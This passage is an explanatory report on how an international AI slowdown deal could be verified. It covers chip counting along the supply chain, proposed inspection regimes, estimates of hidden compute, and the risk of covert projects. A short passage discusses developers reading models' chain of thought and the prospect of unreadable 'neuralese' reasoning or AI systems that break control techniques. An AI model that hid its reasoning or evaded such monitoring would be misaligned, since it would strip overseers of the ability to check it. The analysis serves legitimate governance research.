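# Verifying AI research and new AI chip production after an international slowdown agreement

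## What would still need checking once a slowdown deal is signed?

An AI slowdown deal is an agreement between states to limit the pace of AI development, with checks on whether each state complies. No government had signed one by early December 2026. There are only proposals, most of which have the United States and China as founding parties because the leading AI companies are in those two countries. The proposals differ widely in how much AI work they would allow after the signing. They share the premise that neither government would hold back just because the other promised to, so they all depend on verification, which is how one party gets evidence that another is keeping the agreed rules.

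Many advocates of a deal fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Above all, they fear reaching it quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. One country can do little about this alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their estimate appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

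### Why a count on signing day is not enough

Modern AI runs on large numbers of specialized chips. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the chips and the calculation they supply. In training, a developer uses these chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, a company runs a finished model to get outputs, such as answers to a chatbot user's questions. Much the same hardware does both jobs, so an inspector can't determine what a chip is being used for from its location alone. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Many well-known models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

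A model's weights are a very large file, and a spy would have to get all of it out of a data center to steal the model. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect because they are often short enough to memorize. These are unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models, such as a new architecture or training recipe. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, by a forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, concludes that researchers who regularly enter and leave a secure site will almost certainly report most of its algorithms to their governments.

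Suppose two governments sign a deal and list every AI chip that exists that day, while factories keep making more. The list covers only pre-deal compute, which is soon outweighed by post-deal compute, the chips that companies make or install afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that compute has been growing exponentially, and that if a deal collapsed, the renewed race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much. If the world's stock grows tenfold, a verifier who loses track of one percent of it has lost the equivalent of a tenth of the chips that existed at signing.

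Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a fixed amount of computation also become more capable over time, because algorithms and data improve. A hidden set of chips can therefore train more capable models later, even if no one adds to it. For example, if methods doubled in efficiency every year (an invented rate), chips hidden at the signing could do five years later what 32 times as many could have done at the start, provided the better methods reached the people running them.

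In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, a deal between parties who distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. So each advance in training methods lowers the number of missing chips that a deal can tolerate, and a verifier who counts chips without following the research cannot know whether the number missing is low enough.

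### Four things a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND and its partners, breaks the problem into four subgoals. It starts with the declared use of compute, meaning whatever the party under inspection (the prover) reports about its own chips. The party that checks is the verifier. In a deal between two powers, each would be both prover and verifier.

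The verifier must confirm that declared uses are accurate, meaning that the models and their outputs were produced as the prover reported. It must also confirm that these uses are compliant, meaning that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. An honest log of an illegal training run is accurate but not compliant, and a prover could also submit a record that shows no violations but describes a run that never took place. Finally, the verifier must confirm that known data centers have no hidden uses, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips that could be used for violations. A secret AI program that breaches the deal, usually on undeclared chips, is called a covert project.

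New chips and new research each touch all four subgoals, though not equally.

| What the verifier must establish | Where new chips come in | Where new research comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | A new data center ran the work its operator reported | The log of an experiment matches what the chips computed |
| Declared uses are compliant | The site did only the kinds of work its permit covers | The experiment stayed out of forbidden areas, and the resulting model is within the agreed limits |
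| Known data centers have no hidden uses | Reported work accounts for the capacity of every installed chip, later additions included | No unreported experiments run beside the declared ones |
| No hidden data centers exist | Every chip that leaves a factory reaches a declared site | No covert project is putting new findings to work on undeclared chips |

Chips are physical objects that only a few companies design and only a few factories can make, so most of the difficulty is in checking how they are used. Given access, inspectors could start at once to visit data centers, count chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave, all without new technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). For checks on use, the engineering firm Amodo gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* of claims that the party being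 inspected might have to support: that certain chips are doing inference and no training, that the model a company is running is the one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

The grid doesn't cover research well. Baker and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to large-scale compute, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for multiple months, to keep inspectors out of smaller activities. But a researcher can come up with an idea at a desk and test it on a modest number of chips, and the grid covers it only when somebody applies it at scale.

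Evidence about people can fill part of that gap. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three of which draw on the workforce: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps (devices that record the data passing through a cable) and sensors such as power meters. They expect the workforce layers to offer some assurance with little preparation, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are. The technical layers could give firmer evidence one day, but a determined state could probably get around them until research on them has made substantial progress.

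Even if all four subgoals were met, the agreement's rules might not suit the danger they are meant to address. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may establish beyond doubt that a model was trained with fewer than a set number of operations, or scored below a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, even though that limit is the wrong one.

### What three designs would permit

The rules in force after the signing determine what inspectors have to look for, and proposals differ on what those rules should be. Three proposals come up often.

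Research and chip production both continue under Plan A. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies keep training new models in monitored data centers, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, capabilities pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. Chip factories sell only to licensed customers. This outline comes from Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander describes the scenario; he contributed some of its text and is sympathetic to it.

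Plan A sorts data centers into two kinds. Research data centers may host training runs and experiments, with auditors and monitoring devices from both governments on site. Inference data centers may only run approved, finished models. Companies would open up "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. The two governments would also limit the rate of algorithmic progress, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* confirms that regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous" lines of work. A verifier would therefore have to pick out forbidden research at sites full of permitted research. Plan A's authors put the chance that it or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent.

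MIRI's draft treaty stops far more, prohibiting any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. People could keep using today's AI. The treaty also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement itself harder to verify, and the checks include interviews and whistleblowers. Chip production continues, and the coalition tracks each new chip so that none leaves the monitored stock.

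An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves half of that, a thousand such chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks, and 10²², where the duty to seek approval begins, in under six hours. Both runs are smaller than those Baker and colleagues designed their layers for, which use thousands of chips over multiple months. To enforce MIRI's rule, a verifier would need a much more detailed view of what chips are doing than the RAND framework aims to provide.

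The third design, whole-lab inspection, puts inspectors inside the companies. Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, describe it in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies in each other's countries, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. The proposal leaves open which AI work would stay legal. Governments could ban AI systems from doing AI research on their own, cap how long AI agents work without supervision, or limit post-training, the further training that gives a model particular skills after its main run. They could exempt safety training and narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine.

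Choussat and Khoja argue that inspecting AI companies needs no new invention, because the companies already log most of what their staff do and because American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The point about logs is a good one. The warhead comparison is looser, because inspectors in an AI company would have to judge whether a given experiment counts as forbidden research, which is harder than checking whether a warhead is present. Inspectors in known companies also can't find unknown ones, so to find those they turn to chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity use.

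All three designs leave the chip factories running, so all three require a count of new chips. They differ in the evidence they require about research. MIRI's inspectors would look for work that should not exist at all, which is easy to define but hard to rule out when the work may be a conversation between two specialists. Under whole-lab inspection, much depends on whether people or AI systems are doing the research and how much compute it uses. Plan A would rely on the public as well as auditors to read the logs, and accepts that covert projects would read them too.

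### The politics in late 2026

Some of the pressure for a deal has come from AI companies themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

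The signatories want the ability to slow down, and they think the tools for it do not yet exist. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, which makes it narrower than some headlines suggested. The signatories also have not settled what pacing would consist of. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests naming the automated research activities that carry severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Past the threshold, companies would have incentives to shift resources toward safety work or toward wider use of existing AI. A verifier would then have to measure how a company divides its chips and staff among kinds of research, which is closer to the inspectors' job under whole-lab inspection than to checking a FLOP limit.

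Governments have moved more slowly. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Days later the two countries announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them an AI dialogue. The names differ only because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent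 on AI race with China*, 2026), and the incident channel carries only what a government decides to send, which in Baker and colleagues' terms makes it an unchecked declaration.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third summit of the year, held in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The day after the summit, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and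 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

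## How could new AI chips be counted, and how many could go missing?

The best public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles them from financial reports, company disclosures and customs records. It gives totals in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

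Outsiders' estimates can be wrong by enough to matter greatly under an agreement. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had inflated its world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners, and the error arose without anyone trying to hide anything. Inspectors would have better information because they could go into the factories, but their counts would also need to be much more accurate.

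### From the wafer to the data center

An AI chip begins as one of several dozen identical patterns on a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimeters across. The factory, or fab, prints the patterns with light and cuts the wafer into separate dies. MIRI notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print these advanced chips.

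At the fab, an inspector can count wafers and dies and compare them with customers' orders and the machines' logs. But many dies don't work, and the share that do (the yield) is a trade secret that changes as the process matures. Suppose 100,000 wafers hold 60 dies each. A one-percentage-point error in the yield would then put the count of working dies off by 60,000. To account for those dies, inspectors would need the test results for every wafer and would have to watch the fab destroy its rejects.

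Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market. Each AI chip design uses a fixed number of stacks, so the inspector can use the memory makers' delivery records to make a second estimate of how many AI chips exist.

A packaging plant then mounts the dies and the memory stacks on a shared base. TSMC does much of this work too. Once a chip has passed its final test and has a serial number, the inspector can count it individually instead of estimating output from yields. The chips then go to server makers, who put them on boards and into racks, and the racks go by freight to a data center.

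| Step | Main producers | What an inspector can count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers finished, working dies on each | Orders, machine logs, test results |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped | Stacks that reach packaging plants |
| Packaging and final test | TSMC and a few contractors | Finished chips and rejects | Dies and stacks that went in |
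| Server assembly | A larger group, including Foxconn, Quanta and Supermicro | Servers, and the chips in each | Chips received, servers shipped |
| Data center | Cloud and AI companies | Chips in racks, by serial number | Delivery records, power use |

The chip supply chain has few companies at the manufacturing end and many at the sales end, and smugglers have mostly worked near the sales end. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects indictments and press investigations about Nvidia chips that reached China despite American export controls. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips to a company that redirected the servers to China. In all these cases, the chips left the factory lawfully and disappeared after a sale, so a count that stopped at the factory would have missed the diversions.

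A count also can't rely on one designer's sales. Google's TPU chips have become a large part of the total, although MIRI describes Nvidia as designing the vast majority of AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts their computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's. An inspector who counts dies and memory stacks would include these chips regardless of brand.

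IFP reports that TSMC and the main memory makers are severely oversubscribed in 2026 and that some customers are offering double the regular price. This scarcity gives manufacturers and customers their own reasons to track every wafer, but it also makes a diverted chip worth more.

### China's own production

China is building a second supply chain. SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, makes the main processor die for Huawei's Ascend AI chips and has processed tens of thousands of wafers for them, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. SemiAnalysis later predicted that Huawei would be able to make millions of chips within the year but would then run short of high-bandwidth memory. If so, memory is also the better place to count China's output.

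The volume is still small by American standards. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Ascend data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But outsiders know much less about the Chinese total than about the American one. The estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has such a wide range that the newsletter cites the uncertainty as a reason for the US government to start monitoring cloud companies.

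Before they started counting, inspectors would have to decide which buildings to monitor and which existing parts to inventory. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, so inspectors who monitored only one of them would immediately lose count. It also reports that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced TSMC wafers through other Chinese design firms. Dies can sit in storage for years before anyone packages them, so the opening inventory would have to cover loose dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips. Otherwise a plant could later turn old parts into new chips that don't appear in any fab's records.

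### Inspectors at the gate

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an article on chip production, which would approve sales inside the coalition by default and forbid sales to outsiders. Monitoring would begin with high-bandwidth memory and processor dies and follow them through packaging, testing and server assembly. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, because a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can make new chips for many years. A country could also join, build up a chip industry and keep it after withdrawing.

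MIRI suggests that inspectors might use video cameras and spot checks to count components at several stages of production and confirm that the plant disposes of defective parts. The purpose is to establish a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each item and when. For example, a chip could be given a serial number at its final test, shipped in a sealed crate, signed for at every handover and scanned when it is installed in a rack. Plan A would also require buyers to get permission before reselling chips. Some of this tracking could be automated if new chips reported their own location.

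Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares such rules with American controls on drugs like Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The essay says the Trump administration enacted similar rules in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must identify their customers, certify how well those customers physically guard the chips, and have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. Much of the paperwork therefore already exists, but companies submit it to their own government. A rival power would also want to see it and check it on site.

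The INF Treaty of 1987 is a good precedent for stationing permanent inspectors at a working factory. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk kept assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, which had a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20 from the outside. The treaty therefore let American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gates around the clock for up to thirteen years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could post up to thirty inspectors. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray its contents, and have a few canisters opened each year, but they were not allowed to enter the production halls.

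That arrangement let production continue for years while a rival watched and the designs stayed secret, which is roughly what a chipmaker would want. Chips are much smaller than missiles, though. A missile needs a rail car and a plant finishes few of them, whereas a chip fits in a pocket and may come from a fab that also ships truckloads of phone processors. This difference matters less because a covert project needs tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips in such servers weigh more than 160 tonnes, a load that gate inspectors should be able to notice.

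The bigger difference is what inspectors have to find out. At Votkinsk, they had to tell banned missiles from permitted ones, and their job was done once a missile had passed the gate. AI chips would all be permitted, but inspectors would need to know where each one goes next. Other inspectors would therefore have to check the gate count against the chips at the data centers.

### A worked balance

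Nuclear inspectors already keep accounts like this for plutonium and uranium, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". The same calculation works for chips. All the numbers here are invented.

| One year's production | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made: passed the final test | 1,000,000 |
| Minus scrapped, with inspectors watching | 30,000 |
| Minus installed at declared data centers | 955,000 |
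| Equals unexplained | 15,000 |

The inspectors look for the 15,000 chips and find 12,000 in sealed crates at a port, held there because the building they are meant for is behind schedule. The other 3,000, or 0.3 percent of the year's output, remain listed as missing until someone finds them or corrects a record.

If the factory made more chips than it reported, the first line of this sum is wrong, but every later line can still balance without revealing the extra chips. Inspectors can check the reported total against the supply of memory stacks. Suppose each chip takes eight stacks, so a million reported chips use 8,000,000. If the memory makers delivered 8,240,000 and the packaging plant can show 80,000 broken ones, 160,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 20,000 undeclared chips. The missing stacks may be in a storeroom, and the inspectors would ask to see them.

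Real chip counts can leave gaps that are hard to explain. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of some 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI lists the gap of 50,000 as a possible diversion, but its model allows for the chance that none of these chips went to China. Inspectors can use an unexplained gap to decide where to look, and a deal would have to specify in advance how large a gap triggers a search and how long the other side has to explain it.

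### Why the count has to get finer

Suppose the parties decide they can tolerate at most 100,000 missing chips. That is 0.5 percent of 20 million chips, which is close to Epoch's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. Plan A assumes a stock of 200 million at the start of 2029, and 100,000 is only 0.05 percent of that. If inspectors' counts stayed accurate to within half a percent, the number of chips they could lose without noticing would grow from 100,000 to a million in about three years.

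Individual chips also get more powerful. Epoch's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply that an average TPU had the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so 40,000 TPUs would equal 100,000 H100s. The parties would do better to set their limit in computing power than in number of chips.

Making the accounting ten times more precise takes more work but is still possible. If one in 200 reported racks is absent, an inspector who checks 600 racks at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one absent rack (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If one in 2,000 is absent, the same confidence takes about 6,000 checks. The number of checks needed depends on the missing share and hardly at all on how many racks exist. Random checks can only test recorded entries, so inspectors still depend on the factory count and the opening inventory for chips that were never recorded.

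A fixed number also may not be the right target. If the danger is that a hidden project overtakes the open ones, the threat depends on its share of all compute, so 100,000 chips become less of a threat as the open projects grow. If the danger is instead that someone trains one forbidden model, the tolerable number of missing chips shrinks as training methods improve, regardless of total compute.

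### How much could a government hide?

The AI Futures Project starts from how concentrated the hardware is. About 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that a government could declare, according to the episode summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The remaining 1 percent isn't necessarily hidden, since it includes chips in places such as university basements.

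Plan A separately estimates how much compute a government could divert on purpose. Its median estimate is that a competent covert project in China could obtain roughly 0.5 percent of world compute. The low end of its 80 percent interval for unmonitored compute is about 0.1 percent. Its estimate for an American project is similar, though based on less study. In the version of the scenario that includes a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million, or 0.25 percent.

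MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but warns that "nobody knows". That is 0.05 to 2.5 percent of a stock of 20 million. MIRI expects inspectors to account for effectively all new chips once monitoring is in place. The uncounted computing power would instead come from chips hidden before the agreement, or from pooled hardware that was not made for AI.

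Smuggling is the closest thing to a test of these guesses, and it suggests that a larger share of chips could go missing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock, six times the share in Plan A's median, and comparable to everything that the American AI company xAI owned at the time. Epoch used two methods. It added up reported diversions and scaled the total to account for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts between 10 and 80 percent.

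The smugglers faced no inspectors at the receiving end, and reselling controlled chips is legal within China. Under a deal, inspectors in the factories and at every declared data center should make diverting new chips on that scale much harder. But a covert project would have a government's help, whereas most of the smugglers in Epoch's cases were traders and middlemen.

The chips already in China may be the larger problem. If Beijing left all 660,000 chips in Epoch's estimate out of its opening declaration, it would begin the deal with a hidden stock several times what Plan A's median implies for a world of 20 million chips. Washington would probably suspect the omission, but it could not use an estimate with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million to prove that a particular declaration was short. American companies could also understate their stocks, and Beijing could check them only roughly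 against Epoch's public estimates of who owns which chips.

Hidden chips wear out. MIRI says it knows of no good estimate of how fast, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. Whatever the rate, a covert project has to replace chips that fail, and a good count of new chips cuts off its supply of replacements. The factory count can therefore limit the damage from a bad opening inventory, even though it can't correct the inventory itself.

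### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

A government could also try to avoid the AI chip market by using consumer devices, which together contain a vast amount of computing power. None of the designs would count phones. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. No state could requisition that many in secret. Slow connections between the devices would also waste much of their computing power. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips.

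Gaming cards are a closer substitute for AI chips, since a buyer could modify them for AI work. MIRI considers this very easy to detect, presumably because the buyer would have to buy the cards in bulk and the market for them is well documented.

The estimate holds for today's methods and today's number of devices, and the share would fall as training became more efficient. Plan A proposes monitoring the number of devices. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, the plan would cap production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Laptops would not require a license before then.

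### Looking for undeclared sites

If some chips are missing from the count, the verifier can still search for the data centers that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against relying on this search, because a hidden data center may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training will let several smaller sites work as one. Chips come from a few factories, so the paper recommends tracking the chips and using the search as a supplement.

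In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list five search methods that a government can use without the other side's permission: satellites, power monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. They describe a known way to evade each one, and argue for using several together so that one can detect what another misses.

Satellites are good at checking sites that people already know about. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, looked at one data center in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was visible on the ground. To find data centers it doesn't yet know about, Epoch AI uses news reports and earlier research as well as imagery, and then gets details from permits and company disclosures.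 A covert project would not issue press releases and probably would not file honest permits.

Electricity use is harder to avoid. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. But heavy industry uses similar amounts, and Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so the same hidden computing capacity needs less electricity each year.

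Trade and purchase records can reveal even small numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought inside larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These amounts are tiny compared with the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. Records work well when buyers have to document their purchases and nobody has removed the incriminating entries, but a military program might meet neither condition.

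Informants may be the best way to expose a covert project. A project with tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. The commenter who expects chips to break after five years also puts the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70 percent. This is one person's guess, and it assumes that both governments have dismantled the chip industry and are deeply afraid of AI, so it may not apply to Plan A.

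Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If four independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of finding a site, at least one would succeed about 76 percent of the time. In practice, the methods would not be fully independent, because the same government runs the customs service, supervises the grid and the banks, and can frighten witnesses. Foreign satellites and spies are harder for it to influence, so they deserve more weight than their individual success rates suggest.

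### Could a hidden project overtake the deal?

One of Plan A's authors estimates the chance at around 20 percent, counting both projects that overtake the open ones and projects that get far enough to force the other parties to act. The estimate is a personal judgment that takes everything into account, not a calculation from similar cases.

It looks high next to the hardware figures. In the scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open projects use about 100 million for research, 200 times as many. The 80,000 Hours summary says flatly that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. But Plan A's capability ceiling would hold back the open projects, while a covert project could continue past it and would also benefit from much of the open projects' published research.

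The 20 percent estimate is also hard to reconcile with high confidence in detection. If spies found 70 percent of covert projects in time to stop them, the risk could not exceed 30 percent, even if a government was certain to try and every undetected project succeeded. A 20 percent risk would still require both the attempt and the success of an undetected project to be quite likely, yet Plan A says the chance of either side attempting a significant covert project may be low. The estimate may assume that detection is less reliable than the commenter thinks, or that some projects would be discovered too late. Plan A says that a project of this size would very likely be found, though with less confidence for the early years. It predicts that lie detectors and better monitoring technology will resolve that uncertainty by 2040.

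The number of missing chips a deal can tolerate also depends on what it allows everyone else to do. In the discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage while open projects kept advancing, but might gain a real one if the rest of the world had shut down AI development. MIRI's treaty comes much closer to a shutdown, so 500,000 missing H100-equivalents, the upper end of MIRI's own guess, should worry the treaty's supporters more than Plan A's. MIRI proposes restricting research as well, so that whoever holds the missing chips has fewer new methods to run on them.

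## Should new data centers be built, and what happens to them if the deal collapses?

Plan A proposes slowing the invention of new AI methods while the deal lasts but letting the stock of chips grow enormously, so that most progress comes from hardware. New chips would therefore need to be tracked, which would be unnecessary if factories stopped making them. It argues that the world should want some AI progress during a slowdown, that hardware is easier to guard than ideas, and that developers with spare compute can use safer methods even if those methods need more of it.

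### The argument for building

Plan A favors progress because it expects AI systems to do most of the research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. One co-author thinks this research may take hundreds or even thousands of years at human speed, and that a large population of fast AI researchers could finish it much sooner. Researchers also have to study the right kind of system. If the world had paused before 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, much of the safety research done during the pause might have been useless afterwards.

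The same author puts the chance of a "great future" at 95 percent after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50 percent after ten years of blunt limits on compute with no exception for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the 95 percent assumes that governments act as they do in the scenario, where they mostly make good decisions. Kokotajlo is less optimistic about his own plan, and told 80,000 Hours that there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

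Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that AI systems can do this research for us. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Soares's prediction that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. Soares still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

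Developers can raise AI capabilities with more computation or with better algorithms. A covert project can copy an algorithm as soon as it leaks, but it has to physically obtain chips, which inspectors can count and guard. Governments can also destroy a data center, but they can't withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known. Kokotajlo also suspects that more of the danger comes from new kinds of AI than from larger models. He thinks a larger version of a familiar model is only slightly riskier, while AI systems that invent new designs could break the techniques people use to control them.

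The argument about spare compute concerns the "safety tax", the extra resources needed to do something the safer way. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Later models may reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, because it is more efficient. Under a deal, the parties could ban neuralese and use more chips to reach the same capability without it. Suppose the readable design needs ten times as much compute. In Plan A's scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, so developers would make up the difference in about a year and a half. If the stock were frozen, the tenfold disadvantage would last as long as they used the safer design.

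### What the extra chips would do to a later race

All those chips would still be there if the parties went back to racing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson compares them to flammable material building up in a city. By his reading of the scenario, the stock grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and about 14 hours in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

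These figures depend heavily on how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI's sales data show 2.5-fold annual growth. At that rate, the stock would be only 16 times larger after three years, and the explosion would be about seven times faster, lasting seven or eight weeks. Governments would still have very little time to notice it and agree on a response.

Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Companies would have published even those that regulators banned, so a country that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would own enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another would start one first.

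How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the stockpile could create a new danger.

### Stopping or capping production

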